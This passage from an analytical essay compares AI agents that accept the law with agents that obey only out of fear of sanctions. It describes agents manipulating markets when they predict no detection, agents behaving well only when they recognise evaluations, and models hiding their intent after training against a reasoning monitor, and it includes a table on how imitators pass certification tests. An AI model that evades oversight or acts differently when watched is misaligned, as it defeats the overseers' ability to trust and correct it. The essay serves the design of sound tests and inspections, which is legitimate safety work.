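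They also argue that breaking a legal duty is sometimes the better choice. If a company can compensate its customer in full and still gain by breaking a contract, American law generally lets it do so. An agent with a fixed rule to keep every contract would miss that gain. This objection is fair against rigid rules but weaker against acceptance, since an agent can accept a body of law that lets it pay damages instead of performing the contract. The objection also doesn't extend to crimes such as market manipulation, which Nerantzi and Sartor want to prevent altogether.

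The approach is weakest when the agent can predict detection. In the trading example, manipulation again beats honest trading once the chance of detection falls below 8/102, or about 8%. A trader that can tell when the regulator isn't looking will manipulate the market then, just as Volkswagen's cars reduced their emissions controls when they weren't being tested.

Designers could remove this weakness by making the machine subtract the full sanction from a plan's value whenever it identifies the plan as manipulative, whatever the chance of detection. This deduction would work like w, described earlier. Nerantzi and Sartor note that a designer could also give legal compliance an infinite value. A sanction-based agent built this way behaves much like a law-following one, and the remaining disagreement is whether any gain should be large enough to justify a violation.

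Acceptance may not even be necessary, since the self-interested members in Hadfield and Weingast's model keep order without it. But they obey only because they expect punishment, which gives them no reason to avoid conduct that nobody sees or that the institution wrongly clears. A community can tolerate those gaps if few members search for them, which is much less likely once software makes searching easy.

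Casey's prediction about firms is also hard to dismiss. In the oil-drain example, an agent that obeyed gave up an average of 40 at each opportunity, so a developer that sells law-following agents may lose customers to one that sells henchmen. The people who build and use henchmen therefore have to face consequences for doing so. The Max Planck Institute for the Study of Crime, Security and Law's *AI Crime* project proposes building a compliance mechanism into agents and punishing only people who fail to include one or who delegate to agents carelessly. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that a person could cancel a bad contract that a henchman induced them to sign. Governments could also use agents that refuse to deal with any agent that can't prove it follows the law.

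### Testing for acceptance

These measures all require a way to tell an agent that accepts the law from one that only imitates acceptance. A certificate of law-following is itself a label, and an agent that benefits from one will try to predict what earns it. Kolt warns that highly capable agents might avoid obvious violations during an evaluation while committing others that people can't easily detect. Current models often recognize when they are being tested and behave differently.

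Suppose an examiner certifies agents by giving each one ten disguised opportunities to break the law, and fails any agent that takes any of them. Half of the applicants accept the law, and 95% of these pass. The other half obey only when they recognize a test.

| Chance that an imitator recognizes each opportunity as a test | Imitators that pass | Share of certified agents that accept the law |
|---|---|---|
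| 50% | 0.1% | 99.9% |
| 90% | 35% | 73% |
| 99% | 90% | 51% |

At 99%, an applicant with the certificate is barely more likely to accept the law than any other applicant, since half of them accepted it to begin with. Adding more opportunities of the same kind improves the test only slowly. Examiners would do better to make the test hard to tell apart from ordinary work, or to sample the agent's ordinary work without warning. Developers should also avoid training an agent against the test itself, which could teach it to hide misconduct, as OpenAI's models learned to hide their intent when they were trained heavily against a monitor of their reasoning.

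Kolt suggests that advanced agents could evaluate whether other agents comply with the law. They could examine far more conduct than human inspectors can, although an evaluator built on the same model as the agent it examines may share its blind spots. Kolt also reports that simply instructing an agent to comply with the law can improve its behaviour on current benchmarks. Giving the instruction is worthwhile because it takes little effort, but the improvement doesn't show what the agent would do if it expected nobody to check.

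O'Keefe and colleagues hope that reliably law-following agents would let governments spend less on enforcement and intrude less on people's privacy. Governments would be unwise to do either before they have tests that an agent only imitating acceptance of the law can't recognize as tests. Accurate inspections place little burden on an agent that accepts the law, and they may be the only way to identify one that doesn't.
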